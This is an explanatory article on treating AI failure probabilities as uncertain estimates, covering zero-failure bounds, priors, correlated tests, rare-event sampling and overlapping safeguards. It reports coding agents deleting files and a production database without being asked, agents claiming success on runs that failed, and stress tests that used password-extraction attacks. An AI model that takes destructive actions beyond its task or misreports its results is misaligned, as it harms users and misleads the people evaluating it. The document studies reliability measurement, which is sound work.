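# Failure probabilities of AI systems as uncertain estimates: finite tests, changing environments and dependent failures

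## What a failure probability is and why it is an estimate

A failure probability is the chance that a system goes wrong in a specified way during a stated amount of use. For a valve in a power station, it might be the chance that the valve sticks when an operator tries to open it. For an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software, it might be the chance that, during one task, the agent deletes a file nobody asked it to touch. Each specified way of going wrong is called a failure mode and has its own probability. The methods for estimating these probabilities come mostly from the nuclear and aerospace industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) singles out the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large attempt to estimate the probability of a catastrophe by breaking it down into smaller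 events. Developers and regulators of AI systems now use failure probabilities too.

A developer might give a coding agent, which writes and edits software for a user, 1,000 test tasks. If the agent completes them all without destroying any data, the developer might report a failure rate of 0%. The arithmetic is correct, but readers can't tell what the 0% measures unless the developer also states which failure it counted, per what unit of use, in which environment, and who judged whether a failure had occurred.

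### What the 0% refers to

"Destroying data" is too vague a definition for counting failures. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their tasks, uses a definition that a program can check. A deletion failure occurs when at least one file from the original repository, the folder that holds a software project, is missing at the end of the run and the task did not call for its removal. An agent that empties a file but leaves it in place commits a different failure under the benchmark's rules, and the check does not cover a customer database on a remote server.

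The unit here is the task, so a run that loses one file counts the same as a run that loses forty. Long tasks also give an agent more chances to do damage than short ones, which makes rates per task hard to compare across test sets. A rate pooled over several models may also differ from the rate of every one of them. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks include producing documents and spreadsheets, 36 runs contained file deletions, or 0.12% of the total across all models. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of the 36, while Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking deleted nothing.

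The environment is the mix of tasks, users, tools, instructions and safeguards in which a system runs, and it can matter more than anything else. Do and colleagues tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent deleted files without being asked in 12% of the file-management tasks, such as moving a function into another file or removing a stray file from a folder, but in none of the tasks that involved writing, running or testing code. A developer who tested only code-writing would correctly report 0%, and one who drew half the tasks from code-writing and half from file management would correctly report about 6% for the same agent.

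The estimate also depends on the grader, the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Deletion is easy to grade because a program can compare the files before and after. For four of their eleven measures, Do and colleagues had to rely on a language model as judge. On a sample of 200 runs, their best judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 96.5% of the time about whether the agent had read the right files, and 72% of the time about whether it had done what the task asked. Even 96.5% agreement is too low for measuring rare failures. A grader that errs in 3.5% of cases gives about 35 wrong verdicts in 1,000 tasks, while a true failure rate of one in a thousand would produce about one real failure. The agent's own report is even worse evidence. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, re-graded the saved work of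 five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks and found that every model had claimed success on some runs that had failed.

### Risk, frequency and probability

A failure rate is only one part of a risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk through three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? An answer is a triplet of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its consequence $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

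$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}$$

Kaplan and Garrick reject the familiar formula "probability times consequence" because "a single number is not a big enough concept" to convey risk. Suppose the coding agent deletes a scratch file once in 100 tasks, at a cost of $10, and a customer database once in 100,000 tasks, at a cost of $10,000. Multiplication gives ten cents a task for both, but a company would not treat them as the same problem.

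Kaplan and Garrick apply the same idea to the likelihood itself, and here they separate frequency from probability, which people tend not to distinguish in ordinary speech. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined. A probability is a degree of confidence, and they define its scale with a lottery. If someone draws blindfolded from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 is the confidence that the number drawn will be 632 or lower. Someone can then ask for the probability of heads on a coin's next toss, or ask what share of 10,000 tosses will be heads. The answer to the second question is a curve that spreads confidence over all the possible shares. They call this format "probability of frequency".

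A bent coin shows why the curve is useful. Suppose one coin is fair and another lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, with both equally plausible. The probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for either coin. Over 10,000 tosses, though, the fair coin will almost certainly give between 4,800 and 5,200 heads, while the bent one will give about 3,000 or about 7,000. The uncertainty about the fair coin's tosses comes only from chance, which no amount of study can reduce. The bent coin adds uncertainty about its bias, and fifty tosses would remove most of that. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, makes the same distinction with a balanced die and a die of unknown balance, and calls the two kinds of uncertainty aleatory (chance) and epistemic (lack of knowledge).

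For the coding agent, imagine running it on millions of tasks from the same environment. Some share of them, $\phi$, would end in lost data. Nobody has done this, so $\phi$ is unknown, and a curve $p(\phi)$ describes how plausible each value is. The probability that the next task ends in lost data is the average of the possible rates, weighted by their plausibility:

$$P(\text{failure on the next task}) = \int_0^1 \phi \, p(\phi) \, d\phi$$

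Different curves can give the same single number. Suppose one agent is known from long records to lose data in one task in 1,000. A second agent has a 90% chance of being sound and a 10% chance of having a flaw that destroys data in one task in 100. Both have a 0.1% probability of failing on the next task. Over the next 1,000 tasks, the first agent has a 63% chance of causing at least one loss and the second only a 10% chance, but if the second agent has the flaw, it will cause about ten losses on average. More testing would quickly show whether the second agent has the flaw, but would add almost nothing to what is known about the first.

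### Four ways to state the result

The 0% in the developer's announcement is a point estimate, a single value given for an unknown quantity without a range. The estimate would be the same whether the system had completed ten tasks without a failure or a million.

A confidence interval adds a range to the estimate. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, a 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to about 0.3%. If the true rate were 0.3%, a run of 1,000 tasks without a failure would happen only about one time in twenty. The 95% means that if many developers tested many agents this way, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true failure rate of the agent tested. People often misread it as the probability that the true rate lies inside a particular interval. That probability can't be calculated from the 1,000 results alone.

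The difference matters when someone has other evidence about the failure rate. Suppose a very long record shows that the previous version of the agent lost data in one task in 200. An engineer is 99% sure that the latest update changed nothing relevant, and gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that it removed the fault completely. At the old rate, the chance of completing 1,000 tasks without losing data is about 0.7%. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a clean run of 1,000 tasks lowers the engineer's probability that the old rate still holds from 99% to about 40%. For this engineer, the interval from 0 to 0.3% then has about a 60% chance of containing the true rate, even though it was calculated correctly from the same data.

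A credible interval contains the true value with a stated probability, which is what the misreading assumes of a confidence interval. Computing a credible interval requires a prior, a distribution that expresses which rates were plausible before the test. With a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the 95% credible interval for the coding agent runs from 0 to 0.3%. It coincides with the confidence interval, which probably helps the misreading persist. The Jeffreys prior, another standard default, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100% and gives an interval from 0 to 0.19%. The engineer's prior would give a different interval.

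All of these describe the rate in the test environment. A prediction interval is a range for the rate in a new environment, so it has to allow for how much rates differ between environments. We cannot calculate one from the 1,000 tasks if they all come from a single environment, because they contain no information about that variation. We can calculate one roughly from the three Claude Code results (0%, 12% and 0%). If we treat them as draws from a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the average rate reaches up to about 21%, and the prediction interval for a fourth kind of work reaches up to about 38%. Three values are far too few for those limits to be reliable, and deletion rates do not follow a bell curve, but the prediction interval will be wider than the confidence interval whatever the numbers.

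### Why the number is uncertain

The number of tests is limited. If the agent's true rate were one loss in 1,000 tasks, a developer who ran 1,000 tasks would have a 37% chance of seeing no losses. Customers who ran 100,000 tasks a day would then see about a hundred losses daily from a product with a reported failure rate of 0%. Kaplan (1997) makes the same point in *The Words of Risk Analysis* with an experiment in which a hundred mice receive a low dose and none falls ill. The result rules out a high illness rate but doesn't show which of the remaining low rates is the true one. Similarly, 1,000 tasks without a loss are strong evidence against a rate of one in 100 but hardly help distinguish one in 10,000 from one in a million.

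The test environment differs from the one in which the system will be used. Paté-Cornell observes that test data are more informative when the tested part and its surroundings closely resemble the real ones, as when engineers shake a model building on a table that imitates an earthquake. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of an automated car whose safe driving on a highway in clear weather is no evidence that it can drive in a city or a storm.

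Failures may also happen together. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that on April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. If each loss had a one in 1,000 chance and the two were independent, the chance of both would be one in a million. But according to Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so a single command deleted both, and only a three-month-old copy survived. With that setup, the chance of losing both is close to the chance of losing one.

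According to the explanation the company's founder later got from the agent, the deletion resulted from a guess that the command would affect only the staging environment, a copy of the system kept for trials. A model's account of its own earlier action is weak evidence about the cause. But if this account is right, the same guess would have been harmless in a test that contained only a staging copy, and the test would have recorded a pass.

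### How agents differ from valves and pumps

For some machines, engineers have had good failure probabilities for decades. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's risk models for American power plants use Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates*, whose 2020 update draws on 15 years of plant records. There are separate estimates for a pump failing to start and a pump failing to keep running. Each probability of failure on demand is given as a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1, which is the format Kaplan and Garrick recommended. Each curve is based on many similar components that did the same job for years.

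Khlaaf doubts that such methods carry over to AI at all. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates that engineers can measure, whereas software fails systematically: a design fault causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise, and only a design change removes it. This seems right about causes, but an AI system can still have a failure rate, because in a given environment some share of tasks will contain the conditions that trigger a fault. The argument does undermine applying that share to another environment. Khlaaf proposes borrowing a practice from self-driving cars, which is to write down the operating conditions a system is designed for and assess its risks only within them.

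Chance also enters because an agent, unlike most ordinary software, can handle the same task well on one run and badly on the next. In the study by Sediqin and colleagues, between 18% and 46% of tasks, depending on the model, changed score band (pass, partial or fail) across five identical runs. Setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero does not remove this variation. At that setting, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) still found standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points between repeated runs of a coding benchmark. A developer who runs each of the 1,000 tasks once therefore cannot tell a task that is always safe from one that goes wrong in about one run in five but happened to go right.

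A failure record can also become invalid when the system changes. Nobody will collect 15 years of data on one version of a coding agent, because its developer will have replaced the model long before then. The system can change even under a fixed version name. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) pinned the agent versions and model names in their experiments but still could not hold the system constant, because the software builds, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time.

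AI systems also have open-ended uses. A pump moves water, but buyers may use a coding agent for a school project or a bank's payment system, and the developer does not choose the mix of uses. Jackson and colleagues see this as the main reason the nuclear methods fit AI badly. Those methods assume that analysts can list and bound the failure modes in advance, and this assumption does not hold for general-purpose systems.

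Kaplan and Garrick responded to a version of this complaint in 1981, when critics of the Reactor Safety Study worried about accidents nobody had thought of. They added a scenario called "other" to the list and estimated its frequency like any other, using the fact that nothing in that category had happened yet. This is reasonable for reactors, where a new kind of accident would hardly go unnoticed and the years of operation add up. It works less well for AI, because each new model makes the earlier record less useful as evidence. Jackson and colleagues also point out that AI systems can fail in ways that mask their own errors, so the category may be empty only because nobody looked. The 1,000 clean tasks are evidence about lost data because the developer checked for lost data. If the agent had copied customers' passwords into a public file during the same tests, the reported failure rate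 would still be 0%.

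## The mathematics of finite testing

The upper limit of 0.3% after 1,000 clean tasks assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one environment and that each has the same probability $p$ of ending in lost data. Each task is clean with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ tasks are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. A run of 1,000 tasks would be clean about four times in 100,000 if the true rate were 1%, and about nine times in ten if it were 0.01%.

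### The zero-failure bound

By convention, statisticians rule out the rates at which a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 tasks the bound is 0.3%, so a developer who reports a 0% failure rate from that test cannot rule out 3,000 failures in the next million tasks. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of tasks tested, so lowering it to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 tasks without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

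Good agents often fail such tests. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure, and an agent with a true rate of 0.01%, a tenth of that limit, still has a 26% chance of losing data at least once during the test. A test plan can allow for this by accepting one failure in about 4,750 tasks, which gives the same bound as none in 3,000, provided the developer chose the larger number beforehand. A developer who instead repeats the 3,000-task test until a run has no failures, and reports only that run, can appear to show a rate below 0.1% for almost any agent.

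### Exact intervals when some tests fail

Suppose the agent loses data in two of the 1,000 tasks. The point estimate is 0.2%, and the textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, runs from −0.08% to 0.48%. A negative failure rate is impossible, and with no failures the same formula gives an interval of zero width. The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation to the distribution of the number of failures, which is poor when the expected number is two.

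Clopper and Pearson published the standard remedy in 1934. Their interval uses the binomial distribution directly. For $k$ failures in $n$ tests, the lower limit $p_L$ and the upper limit $p_U$ are the rates that satisfy

$$P(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

where $X$ is the number of failures in $n$ tests. For two failures in 1,000, the interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.72%. At 0.72% the developer would expect about seven failures and would see two or fewer only one time in forty. The upper limit is thirty times the lower one, so a report of "0.2%" conceals most of what the test left open. With no failures, software that applies the two-sided formula regardless gives an upper limit of 0.37%. The 0.3% figure puts the whole 5% on the upper side, which makes sense because the lower limit is zero anyway.

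The precision of an estimated failure rate depends mainly on how many failures the test has found. With $k$ failures, the standard error is roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the estimate, so reducing it to about 10% of the estimate takes about a hundred failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, for a system that fails once in 100,000 tries, measuring the failure rate with a standard error of one in a million takes ten million tests.

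### Bayesian estimates and the choice of prior

The beta distribution makes Bayesian calculations easy. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, then after $k$ failures in $n$ tests the updated distribution is another beta, with parameters $a+k$ and $b+n-k$, and its average is

$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

The prior therefore acts like $a$ earlier failures and $b$ earlier successes. The uniform prior has $a=b=1$, and the Jeffreys prior has $a=b=\tfrac12$. Their effect depends on how many real failures there are to outweigh them:

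| Failures in 1,000 tests | Observed rate | Average rate, uniform prior | Average rate, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

The choice of prior hardly matters after a hundred failures, but after none, two standard uninformative priors give estimates of the failure probability that differ by about a factor of two. This is because, with no observed failures, the estimate is roughly the number of imaginary failures the prior adds, divided by the number of tests.

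With a uniform prior and $n$ clean tests, the same mathematics gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$ that the next $m$ tests are also clean. For $m=n$, this is just over one half when $n$ is large. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the equivalent result for software running continuously. An observer who starts with no knowledge of a program's reliability and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failure should give it a 50% chance of running another $t_0$ hours without failure. Under the uniform prior, a developer with 1,000 clean tasks should expect about a 91% chance of no data loss in the next hundred tasks, but only about a 0.1% chance of none in the next million.

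That forecast also depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior raises the chance of another 1,000 clean tasks from 50% under the uniform prior to 71%. A prior that allows for a perfect agent changes the forecast much more. Suppose a developer gives even odds to the failure rate being exactly zero or being uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. After 1,000 clean tasks, this developer should be 99.9% sure that the next million will also be clean, compared with 0.1% under the uniform prior alone.

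A failure rate of exactly zero might be credible for a small program that someone has proved correct. It is harder to defend for a language model, which chooses its words at random and gives some probability to a great many continuations. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with safety training. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response.

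### What a point estimate does to a forecast

As with the agent that had a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, an average rate can be correct and still give a poor forecast. Take an agent whose rate is either 0.01% or 1%, with even odds, perhaps because nobody knows whether a fix worked. The chance that it gets through 1,000 tasks without losing data is

$$\tfrac12(0.9999^{1000} + 0.99^{1000}) \approx 45\%$$

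The average of the two rates is 0.505%. A forecaster who treats this average as the known rate gets $0.99495^{1000}$, or about 0.6%.

The error always goes in this direction because $(1-p)^n$ is a curve that bends upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of such a curve over the possible rates is at least as high as its value at the average rate. The point estimate therefore overstates the chance of at least one loss and understates the chance of many losses. The probability of ten or more losses in the 1,000 tasks is about 27% with the two possible rates and about 3% with the average rate. The expected number of losses is five in both cases, so the average rate is enough for someone who needs only that number.

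The distortion arises because the same unknown rate applies to all 1,000 tasks, so uncertainty about it does not average out over the run. If the agent instead had a 1% rate on half of all tasks and a 0.01% rate on the other half, and each task were drawn independently at random, the differences between tasks would average out and the chance of a clean run really would be 0.6%. When the agent has a single unknown rate, a clean run would cut the probability that the rate is 1% from 50% to about 0.005%.

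### Rates too low to prove by testing

Aviation engineers met these limits decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini cite the usual requirement for airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. By the rule of three, demonstrating that the requirement is met takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

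Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much test driving driverless cars would need in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

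Could other evidence fill the gap? Littlewood and Strigini considered the main candidates.

One way to make a system more reliable is to find faults and fix them. In test data from a command and control system, the average time to the next failure was estimated after each repair. After the 40th failure, the system had run for 22 times the latest estimate. After the 130th, it had run for 70 times the latest estimate. Faults that cause frequent failures are found and fixed first, so each later repair takes more testing and improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is another long run without failures.

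A developer might also cite a good record with earlier products. If all five earlier products met the required rate, an observer who began with no knowledge of the developer's success rate should give the sixth a chance of $6/7$, about 86%, of meeting it too. After $n$ successes, the chance is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. This treats the products as alike, which is an optimistic assumption for successive AI models. Combining the record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the gain was not dramatic. For a program that should run a million hours before failing, a thousand-hour test adds so little evidence that the observer essentially has to believe the claim beforehand.

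Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run a million test tasks in parallel. Three million tasks without data loss would show a loss rate below one in a million. But at a rate of one in a million, a service that handles 100,000 tasks a day would still lose data about every ten days. The test would also need a grader that misses almost no real losses in three million results.

### When tests resemble each other

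All these calculations use the number of independent tests. Test sets for AI systems often contain far fewer independent tests than total tests, because developers write a scenario and then generate variants by changing names, numbers or wording. An agent that handles one variant correctly will probably handle the others correctly too, so those results add little evidence.

Survey statisticians have a correction for this, the design effect. Suppose each scenario has $m$ variants, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two variants of the same scenario. If one result has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of $m$ independent results has variance $m\sigma^2$. Correlation adds $m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$, one term for each ordered pair, so the total is larger by a factor of

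$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of tests by this factor gives the effective sample size. For 200 scenarios with five variants each and $\rho = 0.6$, the factor is 3.4, so the 1,000 tests are equivalent to about 294 independent ones. The zero-failure bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Adding more variants hardly helps, because at $\rho = 0.6$ the effective sample size for 200 scenarios cannot exceed 333.

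Using 294 in the rule of three is only an approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of a measured rate, not the probability of seeing no failures. The beta-binomial, a common model of clustered results, gives a bound of about 0.76% for the same test. A harder problem is that a test with no failures contains no information about $\rho$, because nobody can tell whether the variants would have failed together. The developer has to estimate $\rho$ from a more frequent kind of failure.

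Failures can cluster strongly among versions of the same problem. Kim and colleagues replaced the names and numbers in school maths problems with variables and generated about 100,000 versions of each problem. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI run at its low reasoning setting, came in versions where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Five variants with this fraction would tend to fail together, while five without it would nearly always pass.

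### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

A pass or fail result discards information about how close the system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led from Anthropic, uses that information to forecast failures at an untested scale. For each test input, it estimates the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to that input shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be well above zero even when every recorded answer was harmless.

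They convert each elicitation probability $q$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln q)$, which spreads out the very small values. Then they take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of $S(\psi)$, the share of inputs that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that under fairly general conditions these points will lie close to a straight line:

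$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Extending the line to $S = 1/n$ gives a forecast of the highest score among $n$ inputs in deployment.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. They gave no uncertainty ranges, and their largest deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test set.

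The forecast assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the data and that the test inputs include the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures in use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, checked the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models, and by a factor of more than 60 in one example they picked to illustrate a large error.

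They illustrated the mechanism by instructing a model to keep a password secret and giving it prompts that tried to extract it, of which 0.32% were attacks optimised against that model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The scores of the ordinary prompts did not indicate how the model would respond to the optimised ones. Angell and colleagues had more success with a related method when they pooled 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, split them at random, and predicted the worst case in one part from the other. A random split gives both parts the same kinds of input, whereas the inputs in a real deployment may differ from those in the test set.

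Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

### Biased sampling with a correction

Another way to study rare failures is to make them common and then correct for having done so. The tester draws inputs or outputs $x$ from a biased distribution $Q$ that produces more failures than the real distribution $P$, and weights each failure by how much less likely it is in reality:

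$$\text{failure rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

Here $h(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The technique is called importance sampling.

Suppose the coding agent loses data in 10% of database migrations and never on other tasks, and migrations make up one task in 1,000. Its overall rate of data loss is 0.01%, and 1,000 ordinary tests would probably find nothing. If the developer draws half the tests from migrations and half from the normal mix, about 50 of them will lose data. Migrations are about 500 times as common in these tests as in the normal mix, so each loss counts as 1/500. The weighted losses add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 tests gives 0.01%.

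The system may have a second flaw, unknown to the developer, that destroys data every time on another kind of task. If that kind makes up one in 2,000 tasks, the true rate is 0.06%. The 500 ordinary tests have a 78% chance of containing no such task, and then the estimate stays near 0.01%, a sixth of the true rate. If one turns up, its loss has a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 0.21%. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate usually isn't. Biased sampling requires that $Q$ can produce every failure that $P$ can, and in practice $Q$ also has to produce the important ones often.

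When failures follow a pattern, a search that finds it can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Kim and colleagues let an algorithm learn which numbers in the maths problems caused errors and sample those more often. In the best case, they needed 156 times fewer tests than with uniform sampling to reach the same precision. They could also distinguish two models that both scored above 99.9% on one of the problems, with error rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. However, they reported results only where they had seen enough errors to estimate a rate reliably, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when the search finds no errors.

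Angell and colleagues apply the idea to outputs. They fix a request and push the model towards harmful answers by adding a vector to its internal activations, the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output. They also mix in some of the original model's probabilities so that no answer becomes impossible. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. But 10,000 samples measure rare answers imprecisely, since ten harmful answers give a Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also leaves out requests for which 10,000 samples produced no harmful answer, so it does not check estimates such as the $5.0\times10^{-12}$ they give for one request to Microsoft's Phi-4. Rewording that request raised the estimate to 0.15%, so even a correct value for one phrasing is a poor guide to the probability of a harmful answer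 for the next user who asks.

Tests on rarer events are less encouraging. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested how well different methods estimate how often a random input makes a very small model, with one to four layers, produce one particular word or word fragment. They measured the true rates, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running each model on about four billion inputs. Biased sampling performed best. But many of its estimates were zero, and to score them Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer would not know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without that adjustment. For the rarest outputs, biased sampling often found no input that produced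 the output and returned zero, the same misleading answer that a plain test gives.

Several methods from 2026 avoid using a separate biased distribution. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but periodically shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. An ideal guide for choosing these answers would give, at every point, the probability that a failure will follow. Before the first word, that probability is the unknown failure rate itself, so computing the guide requires solving the original problem, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out. Liu and colleagues instead use signals from the model's internals, and report better efficiency than plain sampling.

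Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event in steps, without access to the model's internals. They start with a random set of prompts, keep the share that produced the most extreme responses, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If each step keeps a tenth, four steps reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The method works when a failure has degrees, as answer length does, but a deleted database may have no milder version to guide the search. The probabilities also apply to strings of text that the method assembles from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

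Schwarzer and Niekum also object to all of these methods because deliberately provoking many severe failures can be dangerous, even during a test.

### Estimates from a model's internals

If nobody can find an input that triggers a failure, its probability has to be estimated without examples. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the AI safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, proposes calculating it from how the network processes its inputs. In the paper's illustration, an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all too large at once. If each is too large for one input in 100, and the features are independent, the probability is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$. Sampling could not estimate a probability that small. But if the features tended to rise together, the calculated figure would be far too low.

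Wu and Hilton tested a practical version. They record the activations from the last stage of the network for many ordinary inputs and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. Then they pair every first part with every second part, so that $n$ real records yield $n^2$ artificial ones, and count how many would produce the rare output. About 65,000 real records give some four billion combinations. The method requires the parts to be independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu found that its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest outputs. Their own method, which moves step by step through the space of activations, came closer on average, but its errors varied more from one output to the next. The older method did better when they penalized underestimates far more than overestimates, so a developer with those priorities might still prefer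 it.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, also from the Alignment Research Center, go further and run no inputs through the network. They start from a formula for the distribution of inputs and calculate how each layer transforms it, keeping track of averages, correlations and some higher-order terms. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, they estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%. With the same computation, plain sampling has a larger typical error than always guessing zero. The networks were small and had random weights, and the calculation depends on that randomness. Training gives a network structure, and Wu and colleagues say that their guarantees do not extend to trained networks.

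## The mathematics of dependent failures

Developers often put several safeguards around an AI system so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose two programs check every command the coding agent wants to run, and each lets through 1% of the destructive ones. If their misses are independent, a destructive command gets past both with probability 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. But the two separate rates do not guarantee this. If the safeguards never miss the same command, the joint rate is zero, and if they always miss the same commands, it is 1%. For any two failure probabilities,

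$$\max(0,\; p_1+p_2-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. Testing each safeguard separately cannot narrow the 0–1% range, however many commands the developer uses, because such tests don't measure how often both safeguards fail on the same command. To measure that, the developer has to run both safeguards on the same commands.

### From correlation to a joint rate

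To measure the overlap, score each safeguard 1 when it misses a command and 0 when it doesn't. A score that equals 1 with probability $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The covariance of the two scores is $P(\text{both}) - p_1p_2$, and dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation $\rho$. Rearranging gives

$$P(\text{both}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

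For two safeguards that each miss 1%, a correlation of 0.3 gives a joint miss rate of 0.01% + 0.30%, or about 0.31%, which is about 31 times the rate under independence. When one safeguard misses a command, the other misses it too about 31% of the time. Even a correlation of 0.01, which a small test could not distinguish from zero, doubles the joint rate expected under independence. Real overlaps can be large. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous agent actions both missed 5.2%, against 1.1% under independence.

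Correlations are also easy to misread when the safeguards differ in quality. For $p_1 \le p_2$, the highest possible correlation is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

If one safeguard misses 1% of commands and the other misses 10%, the maximum correlation between their failures is about 0.30. The correlation reaches this maximum when every command that fools the better safeguard also fools the worse one, so the worse one adds no protection. Yang therefore also reports correlations as a share of their maximum.

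With three safeguards, the individual miss rates and the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose each safeguard misses 1% and every pair is uncorrelated, so any two miss together 0.01% of the time. If every command that gets past two of them also gets past the third, all three miss together 0.01% of the time. If the three were fully independent, they would all miss together only 0.0001% of the time, a hundred times less often.

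### All safeguards, or any failure mode

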